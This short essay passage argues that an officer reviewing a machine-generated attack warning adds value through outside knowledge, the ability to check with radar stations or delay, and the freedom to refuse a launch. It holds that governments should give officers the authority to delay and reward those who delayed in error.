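An officer who sees only the summary can still help if he knows something the machine does not, such as that the rival's leader is visiting New York. He can telephone a radar station or ask for more time. He can also refuse to take part in a launch he considers wrong, whether or not the attack is real. A government that wants these benefits has to give him a working telephone and the authority to delay, and it has to promote officers who delayed and turned out to be mistaken.
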